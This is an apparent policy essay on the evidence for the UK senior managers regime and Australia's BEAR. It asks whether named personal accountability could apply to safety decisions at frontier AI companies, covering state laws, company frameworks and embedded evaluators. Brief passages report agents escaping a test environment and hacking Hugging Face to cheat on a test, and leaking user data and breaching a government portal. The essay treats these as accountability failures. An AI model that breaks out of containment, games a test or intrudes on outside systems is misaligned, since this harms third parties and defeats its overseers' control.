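The PRA's 94% is weak evidence because the respondents had reasons to please the PRA, which supervises their firms and approves their senior managers. Each firm must also make a senior manager responsible for making the regime work there, so the senior managers who filled in the survey were assessing their own work. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article for a professional body's magazine, points out that leaders are unlikely to admit to being less than fully committed. The PRA itself advised caution in interpreting the results.

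Reid also objects that the survey covered only 120 of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. That is enough if the PRA chose them fairly. Even if every invited senior manager who did not answer had seen no improvement, the share who saw one would still have been 79%. The sample size is a smaller problem than whether managers answered frankly, which surveying all the firms would not have changed.

Firms' answers to the PRA are more believable when the regulator would not want to hear them, as when half said the industry had become more risk-averse. They are also more believable when people say the same thing to someone other than a regulator. Hickman and Brener's interviewees all seemed to agree that record-keeping and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture. In the PRA's survey, 71% of firms said culture had improved. Firms flattering their regulator could explain the difference,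 but Hickman and Brener also spoke to different people several years later.

Asking employees about their bosses avoids some of these problems. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank staff whether senior leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the range of staff surveyed widened over those years. The data also start in the year the regime began, so the trend may have started earlier.

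Records of firms' actions are less encouraging than their own accounts. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that had led them to cut a responsible person's bonus, but the PRA could not confirm that the UK regime had added to these cuts. In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA about only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. There were about 7,850 senior management roles at the time, and the PRA thought the number of reports looked modest.

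The approval process may have had more effect. In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications for senior managers and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected one. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, suggests that candidates whose fitness is in doubt may pull out early. That probably explains some of the 98 withdrawals, but firms also withdraw applications for ordinary reasons, such as a candidate taking another job.

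The small number of penalties is ambiguous too. In *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, Hickman (2022) analysed how the regime was designed and applied, and concluded that "irresolute application" was holding it back. Two months later, she acknowledged that there might be few cases because the regime was preventing misconduct. The people she later interviewed were split on the question, and more interviews are unlikely to settle it.

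### How to test the effect on banks

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the UK regime or BEAR on bank failures, losses or misconduct. The closest evidence is about bankers' money, such as the study of New England bankers' marriages and the comparison of British and EU banks after Britain removed its bonus cap.

Comparing British banks before and after the accountability regime began in March 2016 would not be enough to show whether it affected managers' behaviour, because too much else changed. By 2019 banks held ten times as much of the highest-quality capital as they once had, and twice as many liquid assets, according to UK Finance's *SMCR*, and that alone should have made them safer. Britain also voted to leave the EU in June 2016.

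The staggered start of the UK regime allows a better test. Banks joined in March 2016, but most mortgage lenders that are not banks joined only in December 2019. Researchers could compare justified complaints about mortgages at the two kinds of lender. Suppose that between 2015 and 2018 complaints per 10,000 mortgages fell from 50 to 35 at banks and from 48 to 42 at the other lenders. As in the bonus-cap study, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

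(35 − 50) − (42 − 48) = −9 complaints per 10,000 mortgages.

The second start date provides a check. If the regime caused the difference, complaints at the other lenders should have started to catch up after December 2019.

This design, called difference-in-differences, works only if complaints about the two groups would have moved in parallel without the regime. Researchers could check whether they did before 2016, but banks faced other new rules after that, and the pandemic disrupted the mortgage market soon after the other lenders joined. Serious bank failures are too rare to study this way, so the test would show whether the regime reduced everyday misconduct, but not whether it made such failures less likely.

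Comparing insurers with banks could show the effect of certifying more junior staff, but not of naming senior managers. The full regime reached insurers later than banks, in December 2018, but a similar set of rules covered their senior managers in the meantime.

Australia also had a staggered start, but APRA's start dates for large banks and the rest are only a year apart, and a public inquiry was exposing misconduct in the industry during that year. Scandals also make the interviews harder to interpret. After Westpac's breaches of anti-money-laundering law became public in late 2019, other banks reviewed their controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh thinks BEAR amplified this response, but fear of a similar scandal could explain much of it.

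Britain may soon have another chance to test whether personal accountability changes what managers do. If the regulators go ahead with ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, they could end it a year earlier at a randomly chosen half of firms and compare misconduct between the two groups. Firms in the other half would object to the unequal treatment, but the results would be more informative than another survey.

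### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists can isolate the effect of accountability by telling a randomly chosen group of people that they will have to justify their decisions. In *Risk Governance*, Sheedy summarises the benefits researchers have found. People who expect others to evaluate them look for more information, pay closer attention, anticipate objections and try harder.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, whose 1999 review is one of her sources, concluded that these benefits depend on the circumstances. Accountability helps most when people learn about it before making up their minds and do not know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience cares about how they decide and not only about the result. People who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they did.

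Later experiments give mixed support for judging people on process instead of outcomes. The advantage of judging process seems to disappear on complex tasks, and forecasters in one long experiment benefited from being held accountable for their results. These findings weaken the claim that judging process produces better decisions, though they don't make it fair to hold a banker liable for bad luck.

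The UK regime fits most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Senior managers know from the start that a regulator may question their decisions, and the legal test is whether they took reasonable steps. But the FCA found that many managers were reluctant to say what reasonable steps meant in their own business, and wanted the regulator to tell them. The FCA has declined to write an exhaustive list, which is frustrating for managers but probably right, because they might do what was on the list and stop thinking.

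Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh found that executives in Australian banks who felt more accountable also managed risk more diligently, which fits the experiments. The feeling was strongest among those registered as accountable persons under BEAR (Sheedy). But registered people are also the most senior, and they might feel and behave this way without BEAR.

### Too much caution

These rules were meant to make banks somewhat more cautious, because banks had taken too many risks before 2008. The increased risk aversion that half of firms reported may therefore be a sign that the rules are working. The FCA saw slower product approvals the same way, provided that firms got the balance right. It also heard that the "culture of fear" at some firms early on had largely gone by 2019. In Australia, Sheedy found that executives who felt more accountable were not under excessive stress.

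Hickman and Brener, in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, report that some interviewees described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risks in case they are held personally liable. If this were widespread, managers would probably pass difficult decisions up to their bosses, but 93% of firms in the PRA's survey said that people at the right level of seniority were making the decisions.

The best evidence that fear of punishment can stop good lending comes from *Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009), a study of more than 43,000 bank branches in India. State-owned banks dominated the industry, and their loan officers were legally public servants, so a bad loan could lead to a corruption inquiry by the federal Central Vigilance Commission. Inquiries were rare, but they could last for years and keep even an innocent officer from being promoted. Officers had no explicit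 reward for making good loans.

Banerjee and colleagues studied bank branches where the commission had found a fraud. Investigators then discovered other frauds at those branches at 27 times the previous rate, so honest officers also had reason to expect scrutiny. Lending fell by at least 20% compared with other branches, and part of the fall lasted up to two years. Most of the loans that disappeared were good ones, and officers moved their lending to safer industries. Other branches of the same bank in the same town also cut their lending, which the loss of a corrupt manager at the first branch would not easily explain.

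Fear can also lead officers to hide bad loans. Suppose a borrower cannot repay £1 million. The officer can let the borrower default, or lend £2 million, half to repay the old loan and half to keep the business going, which gives the business a 50% chance of recovering. If the officer faces the same punishment for any default, such as a transfer to an unpopular town, the new loan halves the risk of being punished. If the punishment is proportional to the loss, the new loan doesn't help the officer, because a 50% chance of losing £2 million carries the same expected punishment as a certain loss of £1 million. Banerjee and colleagues found only suggestive evidence of such lending in the Indian data.

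The Indian rules were much cruder than the UK regime. A single bad loan could start a criminal inquiry, and many bankers felt they would have to prove their innocence. British senior managers are liable only if they failed to take reasonable steps, and they may earn a bonus when their lending does well. The study is strong evidence against punishing bad results, but we can learn little from it about how much good lending the UK regime has prevented.

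### Defensive paperwork

Bankers report record-keeping more consistently than any other side effect. In the Australian interviews, interviewees complained most often about the work of documenting reasonable steps. Some firms told the PRA they had become more risk-averse partly because they did not know what they were expected to document.

Better records are also useful, because without them a regulator may be unable to tell a careful decision from a careless one. Joanna Chatterton of the law firm Fox Williams says in IFLR's *PRIMER* that the quality of banks' records has risen. But managers may write them for a future investigator instead of for the people making the decision. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that firms could fall into box-ticking if they think regulators enforce the rules rigidly, and could mistake compliance for a good culture. Researchers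 could test this by comparing banks' files with their decisions, but the surveys and interviews did not make that comparison.

References between employers have a similar problem. Hickman and Brener heard that firms write vague references because former employees might sue over critical ones. Firms also told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with a negative comment on their record, which gives employees more reason to dispute such comments. Even so, 85% of firms said the references they received were mostly or always good enough for judging a candidate.

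### Recruitment

Before the UK regime began, some people feared that good candidates would refuse senior jobs. This does not seem to have happened on a large scale. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said that the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. Hickman and Brener were surprised by how little it affected recruitment, and their interviewees did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money" for taking on the personal risk. The Australian researchers also found little evidence that firms had difficulty recruiting.

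The exceptions are mostly people from outside finance. Both British regulators heard that such candidates were harder to attract, especially technology specialists, though this is partly because other industries want them too. A few firms had trouble finding heads of operations and risk, whose responsibilities are very broad, or saw fewer candidates for non-executive posts. Firms may also be tempted to replace a senior manager with someone similar, hoping for easier approval, but the PRA had no data on whether this was happening.

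All this evidence comes from firms and people already working in the industry. A firm can say it filled a post, but it may not know who decided against applying. The studies therefore give good reason to think the UK regime has not caused a shortage of managers, but they can't show whether it has put off some of the best ones.

### Blame for compliance staff

Accountability rules may also lead managers to shift blame to compliance staff, who advise on decisions but do not make them. Sheedy's Australian interviews suggest that these staff have gained influence, because executives now consult them more. But the interviewees were risk, compliance and assurance executives, so they were describing their own influence. Only 18 of the 41 were accountable persons under BEAR.

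The best-known British penalties do not support the worry that compliance officers take the blame for business decisions either. Regulators penalised two chief executives, Jes Staley of Barclays and Kristo Käärmann of Wise, and TSB's head of technology, Carlos Abarca. But penalties show only whom regulators blame, so they would not include a compliance officer whose bank quietly dismissed them for approving a product that the sales director wanted.

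## Who answers for safety at AI companies today

A British regulator can fine or ban a senior banker for failing to oversee part of a bank. The main American and European rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give no regulator the same power over an AI executive. They place both the duties and the penalties on the company. Executives must still obey general laws, such as those against defrauding investors, but no regulator approves them to manage AI risks or can bar them from doing so.

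### What American states ask of individuals

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company chooses these practices and need not name anyone.

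Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company in this group.

SB 53 makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance. Each large developer must let its safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer accused in it. Staff can also report dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

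Suppose a researcher reports in January that her company skipped a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The directors should know by the end of March. If they approve the release in April and the model causes harm, they cannot say nobody told them. But SB 53 has no penalty for a director who read the report and did nothing.

New York came closer to requiring a responsible person. The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 would have required developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance" (DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators then replaced the whole text and dropped that requirement. The only staff a company must now name are three contacts responsible for receiving inquiries from officials, and all three could be junior lawyers (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The final text also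 preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for any harm.

New York will administer the RAISE Act through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask companies for more than a contact list. But the Act gives it no power to punish an executive.

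Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects auditors to check whether these people have enough authority and resources, and suggests companies could appoint a chief AI safety officer. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results, but no executive has to sign anything comparable.

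| Law | In force | People the company must name | Maximum penalty, paid by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Three contacts | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Contacts, though auditors also assess whether senior staff are in charge | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

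The final version of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance and describe how they had checked it, including which documents they had read. Officers would have certified facts about their checks as well as a judgement about risk, which would have avoided one weakness of Sarbanes-Oxley certification. An earlier draft would have made a false certificate perjury, but legislators removed the criminal penalties.

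Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, calls the first a liability law and the second a transparency law (USSC's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*). SB 53 does not include the officer's statement from SB 1047, though it would have suited either purpose.

### Europe and China

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign the code to defining who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at every level of the organisation, and to giving those people enough resources. This is the closest Western rules come to a bank's map of responsibilities.

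The code is optional. A company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That maximum is much larger than $1 million, but this fine too falls on the company, not on the person it made responsible.

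Chinese rules in force since 2022 require companies that register an algorithm with the country's internet regulator to name a person responsible for algorithm security. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows fines on the managers directly responsible for some security failures. The registration rules cover recommendation systems and chatbots used by the public and focus heavily on content, so the named person does not necessarily decide whether a powerful new model is safe to release.

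### What companies' own policies provide

AI companies have gone further than American law in identifying who makes safety decisions. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board.

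Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of staff did the review and made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designated, could accept or reject it. The board's safety and security committee could review these decisions, and the board could reverse them.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind relied on internal councils to approve a plan once a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 proposed a "risk owner" for each of several dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If xAI filled these posts with senior people, it would have something like the prescribed responsibilities of a British bank.

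Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer most resembles a senior manager under the UK regime, but no outside body approves the holder or can remove, fine or ban them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. He understands the models better than almost anyone, but he was judging the safety of work he helped to lead. Large banks, by contrast, separate the head of risk from the people who run the business.

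SB 53 gives company policies some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. Suppose a framework allows only the chief executive and the head of safety to approve a release, and a product manager launches a model without them. California could seek up to $1 million from the company but nothing from the product manager. The company could also rewrite the framework to let product managers decide, without anyone's permission, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

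### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He cited the precedent of supervisors who work inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

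On October 15 Anthropic announced it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. It says some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

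METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows what reading private documents can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence for it.

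Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Those ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor.

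They have not kept METR from criticising Anthropic in public. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. That is a criticism of Anthropic's reasoning and does not by itself mean that the risk was high.

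The objection about authority is harder to answer, because the evaluators are better able to find out what happened than to hold anyone accountable for it. Bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change, fine it and ban its executives, as one did with John Stumpf of Wells Fargo. If METR discovers that an Anthropic executive ignored a failed safety test, it can tell the company and publish what Anthropic does not redact. It cannot punish the executive, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

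California may make independent checks of AI companies compulsory. In an executive order of September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by November 16 on embedded auditors and mandatory independent checks (Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). For now, the state's new system of accredited auditors is voluntary. A company that uses one can cite the audit if someone later sues over harm from its AI, but the audit does not settle the case.

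### AI that banks use

British financial firms are one place where named individuals already answer for AI. The UK regime applies to a manager's whole area, whatever technology the staff use. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the senior manager in charge of lending must take reasonable steps to keep those decisions within the rules, just as when loan officers made them.

British regulators thought this was enough, but in early 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee disagreed. It had heard that senior managers struggled to assess the risks of AI models, and that "lack of explainability" made it hard for them to show that they understood and controlled those risks. The committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, covering who is accountable for harm to consumers from AI and how much assurance senior managers need, according to Simmons &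 Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

The FCA then opened the Mills Review to examine whether the UK regime and its other tools suit future risks from AI, and how senior managers can keep meeting their responsibilities as the technology changes. Replies were due by February 24, 2026. A manager who had to approve an AI system that spring still had no clear standard to meet, though consulting first was reasonable given how quickly the technology was changing.

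Most banks buy their most capable AI models from outside suppliers. In its priorities for 2026, the PRA told banks to check critical outsourced services independently instead of relying only on suppliers' assurances (Simmons & Simmons). Carlos Abarca, a manager at TSB, paid a fine for trusting a supplier's letter. From March 2027, banks must report more to regulators about serious breakdowns and about the suppliers they depend on, including AI companies. The PRA expects the chief operations officer to be responsible for the rules on reporting breakdowns.

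The existing standard of reasonable steps suggests that a manager should know which decisions an AI model affects, how the bank tested it, where it tends to fail, what happens when the supplier updates it, and who can switch it off. The standard probably does not require the manager to explain how billions of numbers inside the model produce an answer.

Suppose a bank buys a model to screen 10,000 loan applications a month, and its own tests find that the model wrongly rejects 2% of them. Each month staff recheck a random sample of 200 applications and expect to find about four mistakes. After the supplier updates the model, they find ten. If the error rate were still 2%, the chance of finding ten or more would be less than 1%, so the manager has good reason to stop using the model and investigate, even though nobody at the bank can examine its internal workings.

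A bank can sample a model's loan decisions, but it may not be able to find out what data the supplier trained the model on or whether the supplier skipped a safety test. A small bank has little power to make a large AI company disclose this. The manager can then limit what the model does or choose another supplier, and should record why. If the manager does neither and customers lose money, the FCA can take action against the manager, but the UK regime gives it no power over the executives at the AI company who approved the model's release.

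## Whether named responsibility could work for AI safety decisions

Calls to hold AI developers liable grew in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. People who did this would have committed several crimes. But an AI system is not a legal person, and *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that no existing offence squarely covers what happened.

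### Who has proposed what

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes what is probably the closest thing to a senior managers regime for AI. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Thomas wants a similar body for frontier AI developers, an idea Google also supports. Each company would appoint safety officers, and those who sign off on important safety tests might need a licence from the new body. The officers would also sit on a joint committee that could take warnings straight to the body's board. The plan's weakness is that it would license the people who sign off on the tests but not the chief executives who can overrule them.

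Other proposals would punish misleading statements about safety. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) compares AI companies to the companies that published false accounts before 2002, because they too report on themselves and nobody is personally liable if the reports mislead. The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) had already suggested executive certification as an example for aviation to follow. It cites a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors said certification had improved financial reporting. The survey recorded auditors' opinions, and financial accounts are easier to check than a claim that an AI model is safe.

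Tsetis (2026), notably an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argues for personal accountability in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. He wants consequences for executives who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems, but he would not punish them for every failure. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also supports personal liability, because lawsuits take years and usually end in fines too small to matter to AI companies.

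Some senators would go further. Bernie Sanders (2026) wants to prosecute chief executives "when their products break the law", which could punish even careful executives. A bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

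Slabe opposes criminal liability without fault. Under his proposal, a company would be guilty if its AI caused serious harm, unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. He points out that American law has sometimes been stricter with individuals. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done, whether or not the officers knew about it. An officer could escape conviction by showing he had been powerless to prevent the violation. But the court has largely limited such liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

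The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to stop or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. This is the one situation in which the bill would put an executive at risk of prison. Its other penalties fall mainly on companies.

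The law firm Linklaters doubted that the UK regime would work in another technology field, online harms. Its *Blame it on me* notes that bankers were already personally accountable before 2008, and that many senior managers told UK Finance they rarely thought about penalties. At the time, regulators had finished only one case. The firm's argument is stronger against relying on fines than against making clear who decides.

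Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a rival approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Personal liability has no obvious role in this approach. A similar Californian bill failed in 2026.

### A release against the safety head's advice

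Suppose an AI company plans to launch a model on a Monday. In tests on the Tuesday before, the model breaks into a copy of a hospital's network without human help in nine of 20 attempts. The company's published safety framework requires safeguards that the company has shown to work for any model that succeeds more than twice in 20 attempts. The company has a filter that has blocked all 100 test requests for help with hacking.

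The head of safety objects in writing that 100 tests are too few. A filter that missed 3% of harmful requests would still pass 100 tests in a row about 5% of the time. If criminals sent 20,000 such requests a month, 600 would get through. She needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000, so she asks for two more weeks. The chief executive, who expects a rival to launch first, releases the model on Monday. Two months later, criminals get past the filter and use the model to shut down 30 hospitals.

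If the company had copied the UK regime, the two statements of responsibilities might have read like this:

| | Chief executive | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | Deciding whether to release a model or use it inside the company, and giving the safety team enough staff, computing power and time | Testing models for dangerous capabilities, and judging whether the safeguards work |
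| Must record | Reasons for any release against the head of safety's advice | Test results, what remains untested, and a recommendation |
| Must inform | The board, before overruling the head of safety | The chief executive, and the board if overruled |
| Not responsible for | Errors in the tests that nobody could reasonably have expected the chief executive to notice | The decision to release |

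The statements make one person responsible for judging the safeguards and another for deciding on the release, so neither can say that the other was supposed to do both. They also cover use inside the company, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

The head of safety could reasonably be expected to:

- start testing early enough to leave time to act on the results;
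- report the results promptly and explain the gap in the filter tests in plain language;
- recommend something specific, such as a two-week delay;
- go to the board when the chief executive overruled her.

The chief executive could reasonably be expected to:

- read the results and ask her to explain them;
- get a second opinion from someone who would not gain from the launch;
- consider cheaper alternatives to a delay, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers;
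- tell the board before the launch and write down the reasons for going ahead;
- watch for misuse afterwards and be ready to withdraw the model.

Under a duty like the British one, a regulator acting against the chief executive would first have to prove a breach by the company. If the company's own safety framework requires safeguards "shown to work", the regulator can argue that 100 tests were not enough to show that. If the framework lets the chief executive decide what is adequate, there may be no breach at all. A law that relies on such frameworks therefore gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

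The regulator would then have to show that the chief executive was responsible for the release, which the statement establishes, and that he failed to take reasonable steps. The written objection would be strong evidence of that failure. Carlos Abarca of TSB paid a fine for trusting a supplier's letter too readily, whereas this chief executive rejected an explicit warning from his own expert. He could reply that the filter had passed every test, but the expert had explained why that was not enough. He would have a better defence if every other developer also ran only 100 tests.

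The regulator would not have to prove that the release caused the attack on the hospitals. A hospital suing the company would have a harder time, because the company could say that the criminals might have used the rival's model instead.

The head of safety has a good defence unless she could have run the tests a month earlier. If she had asked for more staff to run them then and the chief executive had refused, he would be responsible for the delay. But if she had objected only in conversation, the evidence against him might be limited to what the two of them remember.

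The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then block the model's release, and a chief executive who defied that order would risk prison. If the secretary issued no order, the bill would impose no penalty for overruling the head of safety.

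### What banking has and AI lacks

Banking regulators can judge managers because they have a good deal else to work with. AI has some of it.

| What the banking rules rely on | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A licence that a regulator can refuse | No licence, although US officials have blocked particular models |
| Agreed standards | Mostly the companies' own frameworks |
| A supervisor with inside access | Outside evaluators whom some companies have invited in |
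| A record of decisions | Detailed computer logs, but few rules about recording who decided what, and why |
| Failures that are frequent and survivable enough to learn from | Several in 2026 |

An American developer doesn't need a licence to release a frontier model, but the government has stopped releases anyway. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5 after its release, and later lifted the controls after informal negotiations, according to Thomas. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Such interventions are a poor basis for judging an executive, who cannot take reasonable steps to meet criteria that nobody has stated. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, but the bill sets no test of whether the people running them are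 fit to do so.

The lack of agreed standards is the biggest obstacle to a duty to take reasonable steps. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that negligence, too, is harder to prove while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), but somebody would still have to decide which steps count.

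The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. The Act's general test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The chief executive in the example could sincerely say his model passes, because a model that helps millions of people has large benefits. A regulator judging him would find a rule about how to test a filter much more useful.

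Outside evaluators such as METR now work inside Anthropic, but only because the company agreed to it. Under the bill, auditors would have a legal right to see unredacted records and interview staff, and would report to the government at least every six months. Developers would still choose and pay the auditors, and LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this. The government could revoke a bad auditor's licence, but an auditor that depends on a few very large clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

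AI companies may have better records of what their models did than of why executives approved them. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed records of its old test runs, which nobody had checked, and found three intrusions it had missed (Slabe). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and automatic logs after certain incidents (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). That would help investigators reconstruct an attack, but it wouldn't help them find out what a chief executive and a head of safety said to each other.

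There are plenty of failures to learn from. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has admitted that its agents leaked 53 users' images and broke into a non-public Australian government health portal (LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). These incidents were survivable and can show which precautions fail, but they reveal less about dangers such as biological weapons, where the first serious failure could kill a great many people. Regulators can also learn only from incidents they hear about, and two lawyers whom Slabe cites concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

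### Objections and replies

Punishing an executive after a catastrophe would not help its victims, and the threat may not deter someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. One possible solution is to penalise near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe.

Suppose a careless release has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which no company could pay, and a one-in-100 chance of causing a small accident of the same kind. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. Punitive damages of $1 billion after each small accident would make the company face the same expected cost, and a large developer could pay them. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and experts' estimates would differ by large factors.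 A regulator could more easily ban an executive for ignoring a warning, because it would not need that estimate.

Fines are almost useless against very wealthy founders. The FRONTIER Act's maximum criminal fine of $1 million would cost a founder worth $10 billion the same share of their wealth as a $50 fine would cost someone with $500,000. Prison and bans from office do not have this problem. But a banned founder who still controls the company's votes could choose a loyal successor and keep giving instructions, so a ban would have to cover voting control as well as job titles.

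The fear that safety staff would take the blame is reasonable. Licensing only safety officers would increase that risk, because a head of safety could lose her licence over a launch she had no power to stop. The best protection is to make the chief executive responsible for the release, as in the example, and to let the head of safety delay a launch until the board has heard her objection.

Personal liability might also stop people from writing down their concerns. However, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses examples from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that good documentation reduces the legal risk for responsible developers. This is convincing for the head of safety, who can use her memo as a defence, but less so for the chief executive, who would be safer if she had never sent it. Bankers report keeping better records under the UK regime, but a chief executive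 could still encourage staff to raise problems by phone. The law could make a missing record a breach in itself. If every release needed a signed recommendation from the head of safety, a chief executive could not avoid the warning by discouraging her from writing it.

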